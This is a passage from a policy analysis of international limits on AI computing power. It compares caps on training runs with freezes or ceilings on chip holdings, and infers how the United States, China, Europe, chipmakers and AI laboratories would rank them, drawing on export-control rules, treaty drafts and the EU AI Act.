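An advantage in models is also harder to protect than an advantage in chips. On the same day as Bessent's warning, three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American models. Training a new model on the output of a better one, known as distillation, lets a follower catch up cheaply. Chip smugglers have to obtain every chip separately, whereas anyone with a finished model can copy it as often as they like. If Washington must give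 up one advantage, it therefore loses less by giving up its lead in models.

The ranking also depends on how each treaty treats existing models. Under the MIRI draft, American companies would keep models trained with some 500 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP, while nobody could train new ones of that size. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, new models trained at the limit would take between five and six years to match the existing ones. The limit would probably slow that improvement and lengthen the wait, but distillation could shorten it a great deal. Miotti's treaty also prohibits possessing models over its limit, so the United States would lose this advantage at once.

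A freeze is worse for the United States because the American stock is growing so fast. It would preserve the ratio of about seven American chips to each Chinese one, but in the earlier one-year example the United States would forgo 23.4 million chips and China only 1.5 million. American export controls already hold back China's stock while the American stock keeps growing. Under a freeze, the United States would be giving up a very large number of chips for a more reliable version of a limit on China that it partly has.

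An equal ceiling at China's level would make the United States idle most of its chips and give up its advantage in inference and experiments as well as in large models. A proportional cut of half would probably rank between the freeze and this ceiling, since it would remove fewer American chips than the ceiling and preserve the ratio between countries' holdings. A per-person allowance would rank last.

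### What could change the order

The level of the run cap could most easily change this ranking. Under a freeze on chip holdings, the United States could still in theory put all its chips into one 90-day training run, about 45,000 times larger than a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow. Under that cap, American companies could serve their existing models but could not legally train successors at anything near the present scale. A government that expects most of AI's value to come from future models should therefore prefer the freeze, but one that mainly wants to use current models throughout the economy might still choose the low run cap.

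The ranking also depends on how the United States expects the AI race to be won. If it thinks the first country to complete some very large training run will gain a decisive advantage, it has reason to prefer the freeze on chip holdings. The run cap would block the run it most wants to complete, while the freeze would leave it with far more chips for that run than anyone else.

Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, could support either this view or the opposite one. Systems that do research need chips to run on and to conduct experiments. Under a run cap, the United States could operate perhaps seven times as many such systems as China, if the systems were equally efficient, and might find ways to get more out of each permitted run. Recursive self-improvement would therefore make the run cap less effective as a safety measure but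 possibly more attractive to Washington.

A freeze on chip holdings would protect secrets better than a cap on training runs. Inspectors enforcing a run cap must find out what the chips are doing, and Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. Inspectors enforcing a freeze mainly have to find and count chips. American officials who object to Chinese inspectors in America's most advanced data centres might accept the costlier freeze because it keeps inspectors away from the software.

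Washington would also like a freeze more if it expected that Chinese factories would soon make enough chips to improve China's ratio, because the American lead would then be preserved for as long as the freeze lasted. That expectation is hard to reconcile with American officials' present confidence, but it could start to matter if Chinese production grew much faster than Epoch AI expects.

### Chipmakers, cloud companies and laboratories

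American firms have different reasons to dislike the caps. Some sell chips, some own them and rent them out, and others rent them to train and run models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

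OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, between 10 and 15% of the chips then in operation. Anthropic probably had more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's stock, but their laboratories may have used only half of that. The rest went to cloud customers and to recommender systems, which select the posts and advertisements people see.

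Even the laboratories' share of chips includes those that serve their users, so a cap on training runs would leave most of the market unaffected, at least at first. The effect on future demand could be larger. Companies are spending on chips at a rate approaching $1 trillion a year, partly because they expect better models to attract more customers. A cap low enough to prevent those models would make some of that spending hard to justify.

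Nvidia would lose the most from a freeze, because it could sell only replacements. A world stock of 20 million chips would require about 5 million replacements a year, while Epoch expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million chips in 2026. Even if Nvidia won every replacement order, its volume would fall by more than three quarters, and probably further in the first years, because most chips are nearly new and wouldn't need replacing yet.

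Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft are in a more mixed position. A freeze would stop their growth but make the chips they already owned scarcer and more valuable. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 even though supply was growing. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for one large data centre and part of another. Cloud companies would not gain in this way under an equal ceiling unless their government let them keep most of the few permitted chips.

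OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, so they have much less hardware to lose. But they depend on having better models than their competitors, and a run cap would eventually stop them from getting further ahead. Freezing the world's chip stock would also hurt them, because they would have to outbid everyone else for existing chips in order to grow. Together they used 15 to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's probably faster. Under a freeze, one more year of fourfold growth would raise their combined share to between 60 and 80%, and a second would be impossible because it would require more compute than the entire stock could provide.

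The entries in this table are inferences from each firm's business, since the firms haven't ranked these caps themselves.

| Firms | Run cap above today's largest runs | Run cap of 10^24 FLOP | Freeze | Equal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Little change at first | Weaker demand for new chips | Replacement sales only | Few American sales; idle chips may compete abroad |
| Cloud companies | Little change at first | Fewer customers for training | No growth, higher rents | Most American chips idle |
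| Laboratories that rent | Rivals catch up once they reach the cap | No new leading models, but old ones face fewer rivals | Dearer chips | Severe shortage |

Google belongs in all three rows because it designs AI chips, owns about a quarter of the world's stock of them and trains leading models. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, so it has good reason to dislike both caps. Meta's advertising business would survive a cap on training runs fairly easily, but its attempt to catch up with the leading laboratories might fail.

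If firms lobbied only for their own revenue, hardware firms would probably push Washington towards a run cap, and the laboratories would try to have it set high. In public, though, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company owns xAI, both agreed with Amodei's concerns. Sacks suspects that they also fear being sued if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Neither motive would make the danger less real, but a limit that protects existing models could also protect the companies that made them. Bessent has warned in general terms against letting the large laboratories shape regulation in their own favour.

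### Amodei's slowdown and MIRI's halt

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says this doesn't mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, which Anthropic has already committed to. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He argues that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

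Democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, according to the summary in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei supports restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and acting against smuggling and remote access to data centres. He believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again combined talks with China and "holding the line on export controls".

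The plan depends heavily on its second half. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that is still roughly right, the lead is too short to cover a slowdown of one or two years. Either China must slow down too, or the United States must first extend its lead. Amodei hopes chip controls will help with both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his argument that a wider American lead would give the two countries more room to negotiate limits later.

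Amodei's position amounts to a cap on the pace of training for everyone and a cap on chip holdings for China. An equal ceiling on holdings would remove the lead he is counting on to make the slowdown possible. A freeze would preserve the current ratio of holdings but stop the lead from growing, so he would probably oppose that too.

He might accept some kind of run cap, but even that is uncertain. Kumari reports that he considers a broad limit on the rate of AI development much harder to achieve than narrow agreements, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. He also discusses a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would be less sweeping but differs from a cap on any single run.

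Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* shows the preference for unequal holdings even more clearly. It calls compute the most important ingredient in leading models and attributes the democracies' advantage in it partly to export controls. Bauschard objects that "lead" is too vague a word for an argument that relies on it so heavily. One country could have the best model while another has more robots, better drones or more factories using AI. If these advantages matter more than having the best model, a run cap hurts the United States less than Amodei's argument implies, and a holdings cap may hurt it more, because using AI widely takes a lot of chips.

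Scher and colleagues would give up the lead that Amodei wants to use carefully. They acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", forgoes benefits from AI, and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the winner. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

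The disagreement is largely about time. Amodei thinks a year or two of well-used delay could make a great difference, so a lead of that length is valuable. Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last for decades, in which case a lead of a few months helps very little. A government that agreed with them would rank the caps by how well they prevent dangerous training. It would probably choose a very low run cap and accept limits on chip production to support it, even though commercial interests favor the opposite order. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

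### Limits in American law and politics

American lawmakers have more experience with thresholds for training runs than with limits on chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act cover models above the same threshold. Under the earlier assumptions, about 32,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of that size in 90 days.

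These laws make developers of large models disclose information and take certain precautions, but don't forbid them to train larger ones. They make a run cap a little easier to imagine because developers already have a legal reason to count their FLOP. However, Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had also required owners to report any computing cluster above 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, so the government has at least tried to track large holdings too.

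Opposition to data centres could limit American chip holdings even without a treaty. State lawmakers are proposing restrictions at a record pace because of electricity prices, water use and noise, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). Pennsylvania now requires developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment, and to obtain local approval first. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Trump warned in August that the backlash could give China the upper hand.

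A national moratorium would resemble a freeze that only the United States had signed. It would have gaps, because owners could put faster chips into existing buildings or build abroad. Some members of Congress want something closer to a run cap. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

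These domestic limits could make an international freeze more attractive to Washington by reducing the number of chips it expects to add without one. In the earlier example, the United States adds 23.4 million chips in a year and China ends up with 3.5 million. If local opposition held the American addition below about 10.8 million, the ratio of American to Chinese chips would be lower at the end of the year than under a freeze. Opponents would have to block more than half of the expected American growth, and the blocked chips would have to go somewhere other than China.

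## How would China rank the two caps?

China would probably rank an equal ceiling first, provided it allowed more chips than China plans to have, and a run cap second. Where it would rank a freeze depends on what its leaders expect from China's own chip factories. A freeze is better for them than no agreement if they expect to fall further behind the United States, but worse if they expect to make advanced chips in large numbers after 2030. This ranking is inferred from China's interests, because the Chinese statements below are about slowdowns and export controls and mention neither cap.

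### What officials, state media and experts have said

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded to the American calls for a slowdown on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the question Guo was asked also mentioned fears that a Chinese advantage in AI could endanger the world. Guo replied that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. The ministry also called for open and inclusive AI development, according to NDTV Profit. In the words these outlets quote, Guo criticizes the rivalry around the proposal and neither accepts nor rejects a limit that would bind both countries, though both outlets present his reply as criticism of a slowdown.

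Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, went much further. In an editorial published before Guo spoke, it accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and to shut China out of AI governance. Two days after Guo's answer, it extended the charge to Americans who oppose a slowdown. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) argues that Amodei and officials such as House Speaker Mike Johnson disagree only on the surface, since both want to protect an American lead.

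Three experts support this reading in Qi's article. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, says American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thinks the companies are making excuses for huge investments that haven't given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, also blames American zero-sum thinking, but concludes that the major economies need to coordinate. Ma's argument is a reason to distrust any cap the United States proposes, while Zhou's leaves some room for one.

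None of the three discusses chip counts or the size of training runs. A state newspaper chose them, and their fields are trade and telecoms, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese AI researchers think about limits on computing. Their suspicion of Amodei has some basis, since he wants tighter chip controls on China. The same suspicion fits the MIRI draft badly, because Scher and colleagues would give up the American lead.

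President Xi Jinping has talked more about the danger from AI itself. On 19 November he told Trump that their countries should coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cites the state news agency Xinhua. He had made the same point at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He also urged all sides there to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. In a November speech, Premier Li Qiang also called for human control and warned against a "digital iron curtain", according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026).

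Opinion within China varies. Mint reports that senior executives in Chinese AI have generally not called for slower development, but the country's cyberspace regulator has updated its safety framework to warn that AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it.

A run cap would fit these official themes fairly well, since it restricts the models people might lose control of and sets the same limit for both countries. Under the MIRI draft, China would also have an equal seat on the governing council, which would address its complaint about exclusion. A freeze would be harder for Beijing to defend because the treaty would formalize the American lead. But the official phrases are very general, and "human control" could mean a limit on training or only a requirement that an officer approve a strike.

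### A limit China never agreed to

American export controls already limit how many chips China can have. In June 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said China had "consistently opposed" American abuse of such controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 comes closest to an explicit holdings cap. American officials previously presumed that they would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. They now review applications case by case, but only if the seller ships no more than half as many units of a chip to China as to customers in the United States. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says the conditions are partly meant to keep the buyer's country from exceeding American computing capabilities.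 The limit is a ratio that applies to one product at a time, and the United States set it and can change it unilaterally.

A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule aims to undermine those companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. Foreign data centres need a licence to give a Chinese company computing power above a set limit, which VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts at the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule exempts recommender systems for shops and social media.

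If those are B200s, the threshold is roughly 800 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Data centres that share workloads count as one, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). So a Chinese company can't rent 800 H100-equivalents at each of 200 sites and link them for one large run, though it could apparently rent that many at each of many unconnected sites to serve customers. For rented chips, the rule works rather like a low run cap on Chinese companies alone, except that American officials can license larger amounts.

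Foreign data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the rule departs from what the two presidents had agreed. Guo again accused the United States of overstretching national security.

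The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in its third quarter, but told investors on 17 November that it no longer ships them. Nvidia gave no reason. Washington doesn't appear to have withdrawn the January policy, but Treasury Secretary Bessent said around the time of the November summit that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

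### If the controls stayed, or ended

How much each cap is worth to China depends on whether the United States would lift these controls in return. The table uses the earlier stock of 14.4 million American chips and 2.0 million Chinese ones, with an example ceiling of 10 million for each country.

| Cap | If the controls stay | If the controls end |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | American growth stops; China stays at 2.0 million | Same total, but China can replace old chips with American ones |
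| Equal ceiling of 10 million | The United States idles 4.4 million; China grows as slowly as now | China may buy up to 8 million more |
| Run cap near today's largest runs | Both can train equally large models; the gap in chips can widen | Same limit on models; China can buy as many chips as it can afford |

Under a freeze on chip holdings, China would gain little from the lifting of export controls, because it still couldn't hold more computing power. It would get chips with better memory that use less electricity, and it would depend less on smugglers. Under a run cap, lifting the controls could gain China millions of chips. China would therefore have more reason to demand an end to the controls in return for accepting a run cap than for accepting a freeze. The United States would also find that demand harder to accept under a run cap, which appeals to Washington because it leaves the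 American lead in chips alone.

China might not trust an American promise to lift the controls. The November rule took effect three days after it was announced, and the public has until January to comment on it. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for some chips to be delivered before signing, or choose a cap that would still benefit China if the controls came back.

The people who talk to Beijing do seem able to change the controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also manages the AI talks. It is unclear whether he would trade the controls for a cap.

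Tighter controls also make a freeze more attractive to China, because China would do worse without one. If the November rule cuts off most of the million or so chips that Chinese companies rent, China would give up less growth by accepting a freeze. If chips were counted by who uses them, China would then want the freeze to take effect before 17 February 2027, while the rented chips might still count towards its total.

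### If China expects the gap to widen

Most forecasts of Chinese chip production support this expectation, at least for the next few years. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027. Its analyst was arguing for keeping the controls, but he based the calculation on the two companies' published plans.

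In the earlier one-year example without an agreement, the United States went from 7.2 chips for each Chinese chip to 10.8. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold again in the second year and each country took the same share of new chips as in the first, the ratio would reach about 13 to 1. A freeze would hold it at 7.2. After two years, China would have about 7 million chips without the freeze and 2 million with it, so the freeze still appeals only to a government that puts its relative position first.

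A run cap near the size of today's largest runs would let China keep those 5 million extra chips. It would also restrict American companies first, because they are closest to exceeding it. But the ratio of chips would still rise to 13 to 1, which would affect everything except the size of the largest model. Either cap would be better for this China than no agreement. Beijing would lean towards the freeze if it feared being outnumbered in chips, and towards the run cap if it mainly feared that an American company would train a model far beyond anything Chinese companies could make.

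### If China expects to make advanced chips after 2030

A freeze would then stop China just as its factories began to narrow the US lead. Suppose China took 30% of the world's new AI chips from 2031 and the United States took 50%. Both shares are invented, and China's is far above what it takes today. After about four years, once older chips had worn out, the United States would have 1.7 chips for each Chinese one. A freeze signed now would keep the ratio at 7.2. A production cap would hurt China similarly unless it gave Chinese factories a large quota.

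A run cap is better for this China, because Chinese companies could install as many home-made chips as they liked and use them to run models. As their stock grew, they could also do training runs at the maximum allowed size more often.

China's ranking depends largely on when it expects the important advances in AI. If Beijing expects them before 2030, chips from the 2030s will arrive too late to help, and a freeze could still be the safer choice. China would do best with a freeze that expired around 2030, since it would stop American growth during China's weakest years without limiting China's own growth afterward. American negotiators could see that too, and would presumably ask for a permanent freeze or none.

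The table gives the inferred ranking under each belief.

| Option | Gap expected to widen | Large-scale production expected after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling above China's plans | Best | Best |
| Equal ceiling at China's present stock | Better than a freeze | Parity, but little work for new factories |
| Run cap near today's largest runs | Better than no agreement | Second best |
| Freeze | Better than no agreement | Worse than no agreement |

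China would prefer an equal ceiling at its present stock to a freeze, because it would hold the same number of chips under either, while the United States would have to idle 12.4 million under the ceiling. The ceiling becomes less attractive if China expects to grow past it. The Institute for Progress forecast that China would have access to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, including rented ones. If that is right and the treaty counted chips by who uses them, even a ceiling of 5 million would soon restrict China more than it would like. A proportional cut would rank below a freeze, because China would lose half its chips without improving its ratio to the United States.

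### What China's own import limits suggest

Beijing has been turning away American chips that Washington was willing to sell. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Their combined computing capacity is about 30% of what China had at the end of 2025.

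Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Each could reportedly have up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. If all ten had the same allowance, Washington would have let about a million H200s into China. An earlier press report, repeated by CNA, suggested that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000. For this chip, then, Beijing's limit was much tighter than Washington's.

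A government that cared only about its chip count over the next two years would have taken all the chips on offer. China's restraint makes more sense if its leaders want to protect a market for Huawei and other domestic makers until they can produce better chips. The restraint is fairly good evidence that the leaders hold the belief that would make them prefer a run cap to a freeze, because they are giving up valuable chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s sold for more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

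The Council on Foreign Relations offered a different explanation for China's refusal of the H20, an earlier and weaker chip. It thought Beijing was almost certainly bargaining for something better. Washington's later offer of the H200 fits that account, but Beijing also held back the H200 for months while its companies ran short of chips. It may still be bargaining for newer chips, and the stock in Hong Kong is nearby if it changes its mind.

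Chinese companies apparently want the chips more than their government does. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia chip that American rules allow. These companies would probably dislike a freeze even if Beijing decided it was good for the country.

### Would a run cap favour China?

A run cap is arguably a better deal for China than for the United States. China has enough chips to reach a cap near today's largest runs, so it would give up little. The United States would own millions of chips that it could no longer combine for larger runs. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need about 8% of China's chips or 1% of America's.

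China wouldn't need to link distant sites to reach it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents as of November 2026, well above the roughly 50,000 inferred earlier from its size relative to Colossus 2. Under the same assumptions as before, the whole site could complete such a run in about six months. The run might take longer in practice. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek got only 60% of an H100's performance from the Ascend 910C, one of the two chip models at the site. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would cut the time to about three and a half months.

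Beijing's import policy would also suit a cap on training runs. Officials reportedly want companies to use imported H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. About 160,000 H200s in one place could finish the largest training run the cap allows in 90 days, so even the small number that Beijing was willing to let in would almost be enough if companies shared them. Chinese chips could do the inference, which the cap wouldn't limit.

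However, American chips would keep most of their value. After each country set aside enough chips for one run at the cap, the United States would have about 14.2 million left and China 1.8 million, a ratio of nearly eight to one. If both used all their chips for training, American companies could complete about 360 runs at the cap in a year and Chinese companies about 50. The Americans could try riskier methods, discard the failures and train separate models for different jobs. They could also run far more copies of the models they trained.

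More experiments could also make each permitted run more productive. Suppose the extra chips let American researchers find improvements six months before their Chinese rivals. If algorithms improve threefold a year, an American model trained at the cap would match a Chinese one trained with about 1.7 times as much computation. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than the sevenfold difference between the largest runs the two countries could attempt without a cap.

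The advantage could shrink further, because many of the published innovations that Barnett studied needed very few chips. Openness has the opposite effect. Chinese leaders promote open-source AI, and many Chinese developers release their models for anyone to download. American researchers can study those models, while the leading American companies keep most of theirs private.

China may also have less to gain from a run cap than one would expect from the chip numbers. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. If that figure is right, a large American lead in hardware has produced only a small lead in models, and China might prefer to keep competing. But benchmark scores can hide large differences on harder tasks, and some of China's progress may depend on learning from American models that keep improving.

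The small gap matters more for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which would leave both countries relying mainly on the models they already had. China could accept such a cap more easily if its existing models were nearly as good. If the gap is larger than the index suggests, a low cap would keep China in second place for several years.

A run cap would also leave China vulnerable if the United States withdrew. American companies would still have all their chips and could soon start training runs several times larger than any China could manage. Ma suspects that American companies would keep running while others slowed down. This is a more serious objection to a run cap than to an equal ceiling, because under an equal ceiling the United States would first have to rebuild its chip stock, or at least switch its idle chips back on.

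## How would Europe and the states that make the chips rank them?

The European Union and Britain would probably rank a cap on training runs first, if it were set near the size of today's largest runs, and a freeze well below it, because they have few AI chips and plan to install many more. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would probably also rank that cap first, but mainly because their companies make the machines, processors and memory that would go unsold under a holdings cap. Like the earlier rankings, these are inferences.

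### Europe's chips and its plans for more

American companies own many of the roughly one million AI chips in Europe. *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* (Sherman, 2026) cites an Oxford count in which American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the world's AI data centres. The largest American companies had 87 major hubs worldwide, compared with six for European firms. Sherman works for a company that sells computing power, so he has a commercial interest in making this point.

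Europe 2031 adds up existing and announced projects and forecasts that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts in 2031. France would have 37% of the 2031 total. Some of these projects will probably never open.

The EU's main public effort is a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that companies would build with some public money. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 advanced AI chips at each of four medium sites and 100,000 at each of three large ones. Together, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips. If those chips are as fast as Nvidia's B200, they would equal about 1.5 million H100s, more than all of Europe had at the end of 2025.

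Nobody has started building the EU's AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the competition, moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bids for the large sites are now due on 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, and the Commission plans to pick winners in early 2027. Agence Europe reports that the sites should open within 18 months of signing, and that medium ones may start with only 25,000 chips.

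The plan's headline figure is €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from EU and national budgets, but the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion so far. In Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, people involved in the bids say few European companies want to rent chips for training. They also object to a requirement to split capacity equally between training and inference when demand is closer to 30% and 70%. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the chips would be American. Washington could therefore slow the build-up through export controls, with or without a treaty.

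Britain has similar ambitions and problems. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises up to £2 billion for public computing and a twentyfold increase in AI research capacity by 2030, to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". That is at most about 425,000 H100-equivalents, and probably far fewer, because such totals usually count lower-precision arithmetic. Britain also wants 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, which RCR Wireless' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030* describes as three times its 2025 capacity. "AI-capable" must be a loose term, since that 2025 capacity of 2 gigawatts is as much as Europe 2031 forecasts for AI data centres across the whole continent at the end of 2026.

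The UK is unlikely to volunteer for a freeze while it is struggling to build data centres. In October 2026 Microsoft reportedly pulled out of a data centre in Loughton, near London, that was to hold 23,040 Nvidia chips. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) reports that grid officials didn't expect to supply the site with power until the 2030s. The budget later that month offered data centres priority grid connections in return for local investment, according to CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres*. In November the growth minister said construction would continue despite residents' protests at planned sites, calling data centres "essential infrastructure", according to Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*.

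### The AI Act's threshold

The EU's AI Act gives developers extra duties when they train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a language model's initial training, 1 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning (further training after the main run). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose once its training passes 10^23 FLOP, so the Act's rules for such models apply to this one.

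The company then adds up its computation. The European Commission's *Recital 111* includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25, even though the main run stayed below the 10^25 threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model whose total exceeds the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, which means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

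The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Developers book their chips well in advance, so they will often know before training starts. The company may contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). If it doesn't contest the presumption, or fails, *Article 55* of the Artificial Intelligence Act requires it to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. The Commission can also place these duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable.

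Crossing the threshold triggers duties and forbids nothing. The company can finish the run, sell the model and train a successor ten times larger.

Even so, a run cap would fit European law fairly easily. Under the AI Act, the EU already has a method of counting FLOP, an office that receives notifications and a procedure for changing the compute threshold, which the Commission is now reviewing. The Act provides no such basis for a holdings cap. But a run cap would have to go further than the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act leaves out models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market, whereas a run cap would have to cover even models that are never sold. A developer also couldn't avoid the cap by showing that its model was harmless.

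### What each cap would cost Europe

A run cap near today's largest runs, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would restrict Europe little today, because a 90-day run of that size takes about 160,000 H100-equivalents. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* gives the combined speed of known AI clusters in the EU, which comes to about 85,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025. Together, those clusters would have needed five and a half months to complete the run. The data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the EU certainly had more chips than this, but they were spread across many sites and owners.

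A freeze at the end of 2026 would hold Europe at about 2 gigawatts, a tenth of the capacity it expects to have in 2031. It would also rule out most of the gigafactories unless Europe switched off other chips to make room.

The freeze looks less harmful to Europe if it mainly cares about its share of the world's chips. Europe 2031 projects that this share will reach 8% in 2028 and then fall back to slightly above 5% in 2031, because everyone else is building too. The Federal Reserve's figures for planned clusters, which predate the gigafactory call, show a worse outlook, with EU capacity growing about thirtyfold by 2030 but its share of the total outside China falling from 5% to 3.4%.

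Europe isn't catching up in these forecasts, so a freeze would deprive it of computing power without making its relative position much worse. Europe 2031 also forecasts a more ambitious path, on which Europe triples its share to 15%, and a freeze would block it. European governments seem to want something like this. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) refers to "strategic autonomy", and Britain's AI minister says in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the country must not rely entirely on technology built overseas. If European governments had to accept a freeze, they would have reason to delay it until 2028, when Europe's share is forecast to peak.

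### Would a run cap hold back Mistral?

A run cap would also bind European developers, above all the French company Mistral. Mistral doesn't appear to publish how much computation it uses to train its models, so this estimate is based on the chips it might use. Epoch AI's cluster database lists Mistral as a user of a planned one-gigawatt campus in France, which would have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents around 2028. If Mistral had the whole campus for 90 days, it could train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or eight times a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

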